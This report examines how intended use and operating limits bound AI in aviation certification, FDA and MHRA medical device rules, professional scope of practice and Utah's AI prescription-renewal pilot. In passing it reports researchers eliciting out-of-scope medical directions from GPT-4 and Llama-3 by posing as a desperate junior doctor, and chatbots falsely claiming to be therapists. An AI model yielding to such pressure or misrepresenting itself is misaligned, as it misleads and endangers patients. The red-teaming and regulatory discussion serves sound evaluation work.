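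After the change, one faulty angle sensor could trigger MCAS, which could also act again after the pilots had corrected it. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. Neither was near a stall when MCAS first pushed its nose down. Boeing's evidence had come largely from a smaller movement in a different part of the flight envelope. The revised software compares two sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes steep, and lets the pilots overpower it with the control column.

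### What regulators accept from machine learning

Aviation authorities usually approve software by tracing its code back to written requirements. This does not work for a trained model, because nobody wrote its weights to meet particular requirements. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed an alternative in Issue 02 of a concept paper on machine learning. The developer defines the conditions the model must handle and then shows that its training and test data cover them.

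The concept paper uses two sets of limits. The operational domain covers the conditions for the whole system, such as the weather in which a landing aid may be used. The ODD applies only to the component that contains the learned model, whereas a driverless car's ODD applies to the whole driving system. The aircraft ODD describes the operational domain's conditions in more detail and adds properties of the model's inputs, such as the brightness and contrast of a camera image or the blur caused by vibration. The limits can depend on one another, as a car's safe speed depends on visibility.

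Developers have to collect data that represents this ODD and keep separate sets for training, validation and testing. In service, the system has to monitor whether its inputs are inside the ODD and detect data unlike anything in the training set. The ODD may occasionally be wider than the operational domain, if training on a wider range improves the model's performance. Developers must also freeze the model at approval, so it cannot keep learning in service.

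Writing such an ODD is still difficult. EASA expects industry standards to settle the parameters, and says some, especially in computer vision, need to be defined by meaning rather than by numerical range. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) sets out a procedure, partly by consolidating existing steps, and applies it to a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks. The resulting ODD was more detailed than others defined for the same use.

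EASA also limits what a learned model may do. Aviation software has a development assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Under Issue 02, EASA would initially accept no learned components at levels A or B, and would accept models trained on unlabelled data only at level D. This keeps learned models away from the most dangerous functions if those functions are classified correctly. Boeing had classified an unintended MCAS movement in normal flight as a "major" failure, which corresponds to level C.

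Issue 02 also left out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and what EASA calls Level 3, where the system has full authority to decide and act while a person monitors remotely or not at all. At Levels 1 and 2, the system assists a person or acts under that person's full oversight. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a proposed Issue 03 that covers both reinforcement learning and Level 3, and took comments until 12 August.

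The binding rules are further behind. EASA published its first proposal, covering systems that assist people or cooperate with them, in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not published its responses in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

Industry is writing a matching standard, which SAE International calls ARP6983 and its European counterpart EUROCAE calls ED-324. Their joint committee has worked on machine learning since 2019. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of SAE International and EUROCAE committee slides, reports that the first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed afterwards, and only up to level C. It excludes information security and human factors.

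In August 2025 the committee planned to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gave a later target, the third quarter. In late October, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026, and a report on reinforcement learning was due in mid-2027.

General-purpose AI mostly falls outside this system. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post, quotes the proposed Issue 03 as placing artificial general intelligence "outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified". The proposal covers large language models but strictly limits how critical their function may be. A developer would still have to define a specific job for the model. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggested questions the authorities could ask applicants, including what task the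 system supports, where its operational domain ends and "What should the system not be used for?"

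## What does intended use bound in medicine?

Whether health software needs a certificate depends on what its maker offers it for, whereas an airliner needs one whatever its owner plans to carry. Regulators use the maker's statement of purpose, called the intended use, to decide whether the product is a medical device, how closely to review it and what evidence to demand.

In the United States, a device is, broadly, a product intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate software only if it meets that definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Congress has excluded from the definition software for hospital administration, and software that encourages a healthy lifestyle without giving advice related to a disease. It has also excluded some software that makes recommendations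 to health professionals, if they can independently review the basis for the recommendations. That exclusion does not cover software that gives the same recommendations to patients.

The same advice can be medical or not depending on who receives it. In February 2026 the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) held a workshop on intended purpose, the British and European term for intended use. Delegates thought that telling people to walk 10,000 steps a day would usually be lifestyle advice, but that telling patients on obesity drugs to do so could be medical advice, according to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*.

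The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most AI devices are Class II, or moderate risk, and reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and test performance to one already legally on sale. If nothing comparable exists and the risk is low or moderate, the maker can ask for a de novo classification, which creates a new type of device. Class III devices carry the highest risk and need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

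The maker writes the intended use, so it partly decides how closely its product is examined. TORTUS, a company at the MHRA workshop, sells software that turns a doctor's conversation with a patient into clinical notes. The company has declared it a Class I device, the lowest British class. If the software began to suggest diagnoses, it would probably move to a higher class and need more evidence, even if the underlying model stayed the same.

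### The IDx-DR retinal device

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic retinopathy, a condition in which diabetes damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye, sometimes causing blindness. According to the FDA, it was the first device to give a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image.

Health-care providers may use the IDx-DR software to detect more than mild retinopathy in adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and have never been diagnosed with retinopathy. They must take the photographs with only the Topcon NW400 camera. In its announcement, the FDA warned against using the software on pregnant patients, whose retinopathy can worsen quickly, and on people with symptoms such as blurred vision or a history of eye surgery, injections or laser treatment. The software recommends either seeing an eye specialist or, if the result is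 negative, screening again in 12 months. A negative result gives no information about glaucoma or any other eye disease.

The company tested the software in the setting it had named. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin, Birch and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial that enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The staff who took the photographs had no experience of eye imaging and received four hours of training. A specialist reading centre judged each patient's retinas from more detailed images. The researchers had decided in advance that the software had to catch more than 85 percent of patients with the disease and correctly clear more than 82.5 percent of those without it.

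The reading centre could grade 852 patients, and the software returned an answer for 819 of them. The FDA counted those answers as follows.

| Software's answer | Disease present (198 patients) | Disease absent (621 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| See a specialist | 173 | 65 |
| Screen again in 12 months | 25 | 556 |

The software caught 87.4 percent of the patients with the disease and cleared 89.5 percent of those without it. Both figures beat the targets and apply to a particular camera, kind of patient and kind of clinic.

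Even within the intended use, the value of an answer depends on the operational profile. About 24 percent of the patients in the table had the disease, and 73 percent of referrals were correct. In a clinic where only 10 percent have it, the software would flag about 87 of the 100 patients with the disease in every thousand, along with about 94 of the 900 without it, so fewer than half of its referrals would be correct.

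Software enforces only part of the boundary. IDx-DR checks the quality of each photograph and gives no result if the quality is too poor, so this check acts as a simple runtime monitor. A photograph doesn't show whether a patient is pregnant or noticed floaters last week, so staff have to ask.

Software that does well in tests can do worse in a different setting. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) describes the use of similar software from Google in Thai clinics. The software rejected 21 percent of the photographs as too poor to grade, partly because nurses often worked in rooms they could not darken properly. Some patients then had to travel to a specialist they might not have needed to see.

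### Use outside the label

An American doctor may use an authorised product for a purpose or patient outside its labelling, known as off-label use. For example, she could use IDx-DR on a pregnant patient without breaking device law, though she might face a malpractice suit if it went badly. Federal law leaves the practice of medicine largely to clinicians and the states, but a maker that markets its product for an unapproved use can face prosecution.

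Doctors were allowed to prescribe the epilepsy drug gabapentin, sold as Neurontin, for unapproved uses such as pain or bipolar disorder, and many did. Its maker, Warner-Lambert, was not allowed to promote it for such uses but did so anyway, and in 2004 the company agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $430 million. The ban on promotion gives companies a reason to run trials, because a successful trial can earn them the right to advertise a new use. In 2012, however, a federal appeals court limited the ban when it overturned a sales representative's conviction for truthful statements about a lawful off-label use.

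In 2021 the FDA revised its definition of intended use in section 801.4 of its device regulations. Intended use depends on the maker's objective intent, which the FDA can infer from advertising, the product's design or the circumstances of its sale. The maker's knowledge of off-label use can also count as evidence, but if the device is legally marketed, knowing that health-care providers use it in another way does not by itself establish a new intended use. Otherwise, a company might have to seek a new authorisation each time a doctor reported using its device off-label.

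Off-label prescribing is common and often poorly supported. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, used a survey of American doctors to study 160 common drugs in 2001. They estimated that 21 percent of use was off-label, and that 73 percent of that use had little or no scientific support. For gabapentin, 83 percent of use was off-label.

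Weak support does not by itself show harm, since a use may be sensible even if nobody has run a trial of it. Eguale and colleagues (2016) looked for harm directly in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population*, which followed 46,021 patients in Quebec whose doctors electronically recorded the reason for each prescription. Patients had 12.5 adverse events per 10,000 person-months on drugs prescribed on-label and 19.7 on drugs prescribed off-label. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the researchers estimated that the risk was 44 percent higher off-label.

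The extra risk was concentrated in off-label uses with weak evidence, which had a risk 54 percent higher than on-label uses. Off-label uses with strong evidence had an adjusted risk only 10 percent higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Sicker patients may be more likely to receive unusual prescriptions, and the adjustment may not have fully removed this effect. Still, the pattern suggests that the evidence behind a use matters more than whether the use appears on the label.

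The study also measured the failure rate outside the envelope, a figure that is usually missing. The rate was 12.5 inside the label (r_in), 19.7 outside it (r_out) and 13.2 overall, which implies that patients spent about 90 percent of their time on these drugs inside the label. Off-label use had a rate about 60 percent higher, far less than the thousandfold increase that is possible in principle. But a doctor chose each off-label prescription, knew something about the patient and could stop the drug.

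### Health questions to general chatbots

People who ask a chatbot about a rash usually have no such intermediary. In November 2025, Law360 reported that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited using its products for medical advice or other advice that requires a professional licence. In January 2026, OpenAI said that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness, and it launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users upload health records and helps them understand test results. The product carries a disclaimer that it is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

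If intended use depended only on the maker's statements, that sentence would probably keep ChatGPT Health outside device law. In *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, an essay from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center for health law, Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that other evidence should count too. They note that the FDA can also consider a product's design and the maker's knowledge of how customers use it. They argue that if OpenAI knows people will ask about a lingering cough and builds no safeguard against it, diagnosis is part of the product's intended use. They want the FDA to treat ChatGPT Health as an unregulated device and act against it.

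On the contrary view, the maker's stated purpose decides whether a product is a medical device, even if customers find a medical use for it. According to the MHRA's report, the British rule is that medical purpose follows from the manufacturer's labelling, instructions and promotional material. The European Union's highest court ruled similarly in 2012, in *Brain Products v BioSemi*. BioSemi sold equipment that recorded electrical activity in the brain, and said that it was not for medical use. The court held that such equipment was not a medical device unless its manufacturer intended a medical purpose, even though it measured a process in the human body.

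The 2021 American rule protects makers who merely know about off-label use, but only when the device is already legally on the market and health-care providers are the ones using it. ChatGPT Health has no FDA authorisation, and patients use it themselves, so the FDA could count OpenAI's knowledge against it. This does not prove the Petrie-Flom argument, because the FDA would still have to weigh all the evidence of intent, including a clear disclaimer.

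A general-purpose model can function as a medical device without being regulated as one, even when its users are professionals. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter gave GPT-4 and Llama-3 the FDA's criteria for decision-support software that is not a device and told them to stay within those criteria. The models mostly did so for questions about preventive care. In emergencies they often gave specific, urgent directions, which the FDA regards as a device function, and the researchers could also elicit such advice by posing as a desperate junior doctor. The written instruction was not enough to keep these models within the legal category, though both are now old and newer ones may follow it better.

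MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that consumer chatbots did not fall under the FDA's purview. This leaves the public with less protection than it has against off-label drug use. Off-label uses of a drug can be compared with its approved use, and doctors in Quebec recorded why they prescribed drugs and why they stopped them. A general chatbot has no approved medical use to compare against, and nobody systematically records what happens to people who ask one about a cough.

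### What the FDA cleared UpDoc to do

In June 2026, UpDoc announced FDA clearance for what it called the first medical software with a patient-facing large language model (a system trained to produce text), according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*. Two weeks earlier, the Congressional Research Service had written that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device. In September, a health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive the same, although the FDA had by then authorised more than 1,500 devices with some AI component.

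The clearance documents largely explain the discrepancy. The FDA cleared UpDoc on 23 December 2025 for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin (FDA, 2025). A clinician enters a treatment plan that includes the insulin type, starting and maximum doses, target blood sugar and rules for adjusting the dose. Patients report their blood sugar, meals, symptoms and doses by typing, tapping or speaking to the "UpDoc Agent". A separate part of the software calculates the next dose from the clinician's plan.

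None of the clearance letter, its attached summary and the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* mentions a language model. Under the change plan the FDA approved, UpDoc may add languages, insulins and ways of entering data without a new application, but it must keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same dose. The regulatory consultancy Innolitics described the result as "conversation on the outside and a deterministic protocol on the inside" in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

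This is close to a working envelope. The stated boundary excludes type 1 diabetes. If a patient reports a symptom that the clinician's plan does not cover, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention, so it has a monitor and a fallback. By default it may not change a dose by more than 20 percent at a time, which is a consequence bound, a limit on the harm a system can do regardless of its decisions. If the software repeatedly misheard blood sugar readings as too high, a dose of 20 units could rise to 24, then to almost 29, then to about 35, but never past the clinician's maximum.

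The evidence is thinner. UpDoc ran no clinical trial and instead compared its product with d-Nav, an older dose calculator that patients operated by keypad. The tests covered software, cybersecurity and whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely. The published summaries don't include how often the agent misheard or misreported a number. The cap on dose changes applies only to the calculation. If the calculator produced fourteen and the agent said "forty", the cap would not prevent the error, although patients can check their current instructions in the app.

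### The FDA's discussion paper

At the first meeting of the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, in November 2024, an FDA scientist listed the problem of defining a product's intended use when its inputs and outputs are open-ended, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. The committee's second meeting, in November 2025, covered mental health. Experts there raised concerns about people using unregulated chatbots for support, and one researcher noted that some commercial chatbots falsely claimed to be therapists.

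On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions for industry and the public. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy, according to the agency's page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA has usually tested software on a representative sample of its inputs and outputs, but the paper acknowledges that for generative devices the range "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

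The FDA suggests sorting each function of a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Independence ranges from giving general information, to directing someone to act, to taking action under supervision or alone. According to Innolitics, advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy scores low and advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain scores high, although both are only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an answer would not lower its score. The FDA would also look at realistic conversations from beginning to end, because a chat can start with general information and drift into telling the patient what to do.

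The FDA is considering a competency assessment, loosely modelled on how doctors qualify, instead of exhaustive testing. The maker would first run the finished product, not just the underlying model, through benchmarks in up to ten areas, such as clinical knowledge, recognising emergencies and performance across patient groups. One area is whether the device stays within its intended use. Testers would try to push it outside that use with trick prompts, emotional pressure and long conversations, and would also mark it down for refusing too much.

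The maker would then check the device in conditions closer to real care. It might test the software on old patient records, run it alongside clinicians who cannot see its answers, or hire actors to play patients. Riskier devices might need a prospective study, in which researchers follow patients as they use the product.

A competency assessment would still limit the conditions of use, but it would change the evidence that a system works within them. IDx-DR's trial measured one decision on the kind of patient the system would be used on. A competency assessment tests a sample of abilities and depends on those abilities carrying over to untested questions. Doctors qualify in roughly this way, but there is much less experience of whether a language model that passes an examination will also handle the cases it is given afterward.

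The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release if makers monitored their devices more closely afterwards. Innolitics, which advises device makers and has argued for this approach since 2024, thinks monitoring catches failures no earlier study could predict. That is plausible, but some patients will experience those failures before they are caught. The FDA's TEMPO pilot already lets companies collect data from real use without prior authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent.

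The FDA's discussion paper does not settle which generative functions count as devices, or how its risk grid relates to the three existing device classes, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) adds that the FDA asks makers to meet criteria fixed in advance without explaining how to derive them for a product with such varied outputs. Deriving them requires knowing the product's intended use. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks the FDA to reserve the word "device" for products that meet the legal definition. The FDA had received more than 500 comments by the time the comment period closed in October, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

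### Holding a chatbot to its purpose

The MHRA workshop dealt only with products built on language models, and its report records the delegates' views, not the agency's policy. The company Numan treats its AI health coach, Nu, as a wellness tool and wants it to explain customers' own blood test results. Delegates thought Nu would approach the legal boundary once it used an individual's medical data to manage, diagnose or treat a condition. ChatGPT Health's help with test results looks fairly similar.

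Delegates also thought that saying "You have this disease" would probably make a product a device, while "You may have this disease" leaves the decision to the user. The distinction seems fragile, since a frightened patient may act on either sentence, and a maker could switch from one to the other with a line of instructions to the model. The FDA's approach to "talk to your doctor" would discourage that kind of rewording. On disclaimers, the delegates agreed with the Petrie-Flom essay. They felt regulators should look at what a product actually does and the risks it poses, and makers should build in technical safeguards against use outside the intended purpose.

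However, delegates feared that if a regulated product refuses questions outside its purpose, it will lose business because users will take those questions to a general chatbot. They recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice. This would remove the unfair competition, but it would also take away a source of help from people who cannot easily see a doctor. The report does not estimate how many of them would use a regulated product instead.

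### Do language models break the framework?

Scholars disagree about whether these are problems of enforcement or something deeper. In *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, which deals mainly with European law, Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025) argue that the problem is deeper. A device maker normally works forwards, stating a purpose, listing the hazards that could follow and reducing them one by one. The maker of a language model cannot foresee most of its uses, so the list of hazards has no clear starting point. Onitiu et al. therefore want risk management to also work backwards, from the harms a model's outputs could cause to the safeguards and limits it needs.

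In a published reply, other scholars compare language models with older products that had many uses, and conclude that the existing framework can handle the models. Nobody lists every operation a surgeon may use a scalpel for. The FDA has cleared surgical lasers for purposes as broad as cutting soft tissue, and in 1998 it issued guidance on when a general purpose also covers a more specific one. Off-label prescribing is another case in which regulators tolerate uses they never reviewed.

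The comparison holds best where a trained person stands between the product and the patient. A laser's effect on tissue is also fairly predictable, like the load on a wing, so evidence from one operation applies to the next. A language model's answer can change with the wording of the question, and the person asking may be unable to notice a mistake. When a company builds a model into an insulin app, the old framework still works, because the company has to state a purpose and a clinician sets the plan.

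Intended use is harder to apply to a general chatbot. American regulations have long exempted some makers of general-purpose articles, such as chemical reagents and laboratory equipment, from registering with the FDA. The exemption applies only if people trained in using the articles generally know what they are for, and the maker does not label or promote them for medical use. A chatbot open to everyone fails the first condition, and the name ChatGPT Health makes the second hard to meet.

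## How are human professionals bounded?

Doctors are general-purpose too. The state lets a new physician practise after she passes exams and spends a few years under supervision, though no examiner has watched her treat every disease. Legislators limit which activities she may perform without listing the situations she may face, and rely on her to notice when a case is beyond her.

A clinician's scope of practice is the set of activities she is legally permitted to perform. An ODD is mostly a list of conditions, such as rain or road type, whereas a scope of practice is mostly a list of tasks. A clinician whose scope includes diagnosing pneumonia may diagnose it in a patient with any combination of other illnesses, even one she has never seen before.

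### Three limits on a nurse practitioner

Nurse practitioners are registered nurses with a graduate degree who can diagnose illness, order tests and prescribe drugs. They train for several hundred supervised clinical hours, compared with more than ten thousand for a physician, and American states disagree about how much independence that training justifies. Roughly half let them work on their own, and the others require a physician's supervision or a formal agreement with one. In Texas, for instance, a nurse practitioner needs a written agreement with a physician to prescribe drugs.

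A professional's employer usually sets a narrower limit than the law does. Hospitals check each clinician's training and record, then grant her "privileges", a list of the procedures she may perform there. State law might let her stitch a deep wound while the hospital reserves that job for surgeons.

A nurse practitioner is also limited by her own competence. A family nurse practitioner should not adjust a ventilator she has never used, even if the law and her clinic's policy allow it. Legislators revisit the legal limit every few years, and hospitals typically review privileges every two or three, but only the nurse practitioner can judge whether the care a particular patient needs is within her competence.

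### Rules for unfamiliar work

Professions have written rules for work outside a member's competence. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.1, which most states have adopted in some form, requires lawyers to be competent in each matter they take on. According to the official comment, a lawyer may still accept work in a field that is wholly new to her if she does the necessary study or works with a lawyer of established competence. A divorce lawyer could take a patent dispute on those terms, for example. In an emergency, a lawyer may help outside her competence when referring the client elsewhere is impractical, but only as far as the emergency requires.

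Under the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers, engineers may take an assignment only if education or experience has qualified them in the specific technical field, and they may not sign plans on subjects outside their competence. An engineer can still coordinate a whole building project, as long as a qualified engineer signs each part.

Medical schools and hospitals release trainees from supervision task by task. In 2005 the Dutch education researcher Olle ten Cate proposed dividing clinical work into "entrustable professional activities", which a supervisor can hand over once a trainee has shown she can do them. Supervisors usually place the trainee on a five-step scale for each activity: she watches, acts with a supervisor in the room, acts with one on call, acts alone, or supervises others. A resident might admit pneumonia patients alone at night but still need a supervisor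 in the room when she inserts a chest drain. Supervisors also consider whether a trainee admits mistakes and calls for help in time, because even a skilled trainee is dangerous to leave alone if she hides her uncertainty.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires pilots to hold a type rating for each kind of jet and for other aircraft above 12,500 pounds at take-off, so a 737 captain needs a new rating to fly an Airbus A320. This limit depends on which aircraft the FAA counts as the same type. The FAA put the 737 MAX under the existing 737 rating and let experienced pilots convert with a short computer course. Boeing had left MCAS, the software behind the two MAX crashes, out of the pilots' manual.

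### What happens when the boundary moves

Nurse practitioners' scope of practice has widened over several decades, and researchers have measured some of the results. In the best-known trial, *Primary Care Outcomes in Patients Treated by Nurse Practitioners or Physicians* (2000), Mary Mundinger and colleagues randomly assigned 1,316 patients in New York, 806 to a clinic staffed by seven nurse practitioners and 510 to clinics staffed by 17 physicians. The patients had no regular doctor, and most were Hispanic women. The nurse practitioners had the same authority and administrative duties as the physicians.

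Six months later the researchers found no significant difference in patients' health, or in test results for diabetes or asthma. Patients with high blood pressure did slightly better with nurse practitioners, averaging a diastolic reading of 82 against 85 with physicians. Use of health services was similar after a year.

*The Productivity of Professions* (David Chan and Yiqun Chen, 2022) reports a less favourable result. It covers about 1.1 million visits to 44 emergency departments run by the Veterans Health Administration, which had recently let nurse practitioners practise without physician supervision. Patients were not randomised, but those who happened to arrive when more nurse practitioners were on duty were more likely to see one, and Chan and Chen used this variation to separate the effect of the clinician from that of the illness. Nurse practitioners kept patients 11 percent longer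 and raised the cost of the visit by 7 percent. Their patients had 20 percent more preventable hospital admissions over the next 30 days. The gap was wider for complicated cases.

The two studies are compatible. A trial of Mundinger's size could not have detected Chan and Chen's effect on admissions. If 1 percent of patients normally have a preventable admission, 806 patients would produce about eight, and a 20 percent increase would add fewer than two. Primary care also involves many return visits and familiar chronic diseases, whereas an emergency department must treat whatever problems patients arrive with. Legislators who relied on the trial to widen emergency practice would be using evidence from one operating envelope to approve practice in another.

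Chan and Chen also found that performance varied more among nurse practitioners and among physicians than between the two professions. A randomly chosen nurse practitioner performed better than a randomly chosen physician 38 percent of the time. A professional title is therefore a crude guide to competence, which is one reason hospitals add their own checks.

### Why the limits work for people

An examiner can test a small part of what a candidate knows and infer much of the rest, because human abilities go together in familiar ways. Anyone who can explain kidney failure can almost certainly also tell when a patient is confused or when a chart belongs to someone else. It is much harder to predict one of a language model's abilities from another. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, a review of 39 benchmarks, reports that OpenAI's o1-preview scored 96 percent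 on questions drawn from the American medical licensing exam. An earlier review had found only four peer-reviewed studies of language models in use in clinics. Newer models are far stronger, but a higher exam score alone doesn't show that a model will perform well on the ward. Nica, Istrate and Povoa (2026), in *Passing is not entrusting*, doubt that correct answers reliably show readiness for independent practice even in human candidates.

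Professionals are also supposed to know when to ask for help, but some are overconfident and others are too embarrassed to wake a senior colleague. An AI system can hand a case to a person too, and it never feels embarrassed, but it can be wrong without showing any sign of doubt. Developers can write rules that trigger a handoff for dangers they foresee, such as pregnancy or a conflicting dose, but an experienced nurse may call a doctor because something she can't yet name bothers her about the patient.

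Personal liability gives professionals a reason to be careful, because they can lose their licence, and with it their livelihood, over a serious mistake. A model has no livelihood to lose, but liability could push its developer to test more thoroughly, as it does with aircraft makers. American courts have hardly begun to settle liability for medical AI. The Stanford law professor Michelle Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not worked out whether the company behind an AI prescriber would bear the responsibility a signing doctor normally has.

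Human professionals work slowly, and other people see much of what they do. A physician who sees 20 patients a day for 230 days a year has 4,600 consultations, and a careless physician will eventually alarm a pharmacist or a nurse. Doctronic, a company whose chatbot answers health questions, told Utah in 2025 that it had handled more than 14 million chats in about two years. At 4,600 a year, that many would take a physician about 3,000 years, and nearly all of them took place with no colleague observing. Software does keep complete records, which hospitals lack for their doctors, so auditors could in principle examine far more of its work. They would need software to read it all, and that software might miss the same errors.

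Blind spots matter most when everyone has the same ones. Suppose a clinician misses a dangerous drug interaction with probability p, and a second clinician, equally good, checks her work. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

chance that both miss it = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two professionals each miss a problem 5 percent of the time and their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), both miss it 0.25 percent of the time. Two people who learned from the same textbook might have a ρ of 0.3, and both would then miss it about 1.7 percent of the time. For two copies of one model, ρ may be close to 1 for errors that come from training, so a second opinion barely improves on 5 percent.

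If each of a country's 10,000 physicians independently has a 1 percent chance of holding some mistaken belief about a drug, about 100 will hold it, and colleagues can correct them. If all the patients consult one model with a 1 percent chance of the same mistake, the expected harm is equal, but it falls on either everybody or nobody. A pattern across thousands of identical systems does show up sooner in pooled records, and a developer who finds the flaw can fix every copy overnight, though a bad update reaches every patient just as fast.

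### Licensing a model like a clinician

Some health-policy scholars want to regulate clinical AI roughly as states regulate doctors. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) begin by noting that the FDA has cleared AI tools mostly for narrow, well-defined tasks, while language models are not limited to such tasks. They also cite a bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act, that would let AI systems prescribe drugs without human sign-off.

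Under their proposal, developers would obtain a licence for the base model, and the licensing authority would set minimum performance thresholds and the model's scope of practice, according to *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?* from CHLPI, Harvard's health law centre. "Digital boards" would handle complaints. They could put a system on probation, demand a patch, suspend or revoke its licence, and keep a public database of disciplined models, according to Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* Supervising clinicians and their institutions would be liable for high-risk functions, while developers would become liable as their systems gained autonomy. Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent* reports that Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter have since endorsed licensing, particularly for systems that plan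 and carry out tasks without supervision.

The idea has influenced the competency assessment that the FDA floated in August. Eglovitch reports that the agency cited two studies proposing exams, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting. Some of these elements transfer to software better than others.

Exams are the weakest of these, for the reasons above. There is also a question of whether to test the base model or the finished product. Patients never use a base model alone, since a company adds instructions, filters and a source of medical records, any of which can change the answers. The FDA would assess the finished product, which seems the better choice.

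Supervised practice transfers best to AI, because it measures the system on the patients and tasks it will have. Periodic review suits people because they change slowly, but a developer may replace a model several times a year. Each replacement is in effect a new practitioner under the old one's name, so a licence would have to apply to a fixed version. Suspension could also be hard to use. Suspending one doctor inconveniences her patients, but suspending a model used in thousands of clinics might leave a region short of care, so a board might hesitate to do it.

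### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is trying something close to supervised practice with AI. In October 2025 the state signed a 12-month agreement with the company Doctronic. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the company's AI renew existing prescriptions for 192 listed drugs, including common blood pressure pills and antidepressants. The state's licensing division agreed not to treat these renewals as unlawful conduct, a category that includes practising without a licence.

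The AI checks the patient's identity, a photo of the prescription and a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other drugs and recent changes in health. It cannot start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It must pass the patient to a physician if information conflicts or the case looks complicated, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. Under the original plan, physicians would approve each renewal for the first 250 patients, review the next 1,000 afterwards, and then check 5 to 10 percent a month.

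The service went live in January 2026. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that it had learned of the agreement only after the launch, and asked for an immediate suspension. It argued that each refill needs clinical judgment, because patients can otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that practising doctors had vetted the plan and that a physician was still approving every renewal.

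Utah later tightened the rule for ending that stage. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs its own 250 prescriptions before physicians stop checking them in advance. The earlier requirement of 250 approvals across 192 drugs averaged about 1.3 per drug, and many drugs might have had none, since a few common pills presumably make up most requests. Officials also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms.

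Evidence from the pilot is still thin. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic itself had used a published risk scale to rate the disagreements between its AI and the physicians, and judged them "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers had found potential weaknesses under deliberate attack, and the office had no robust evidence of benefits. In July, physicians were still reviewing every order, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The pilot has therefore produced much more evidence about the AI under physician review than about the AI alone.

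Agreement rates, which decide when supervision loosens, also have limits as evidence. A second company, Legion Health, needs more than 98 percent agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99 percent on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. Four trivial disagreements would count the same as four dangerous ones unless somebody grades them, as Doctronic's reviewers do. A tired reviewer's approval also counts as agreement.

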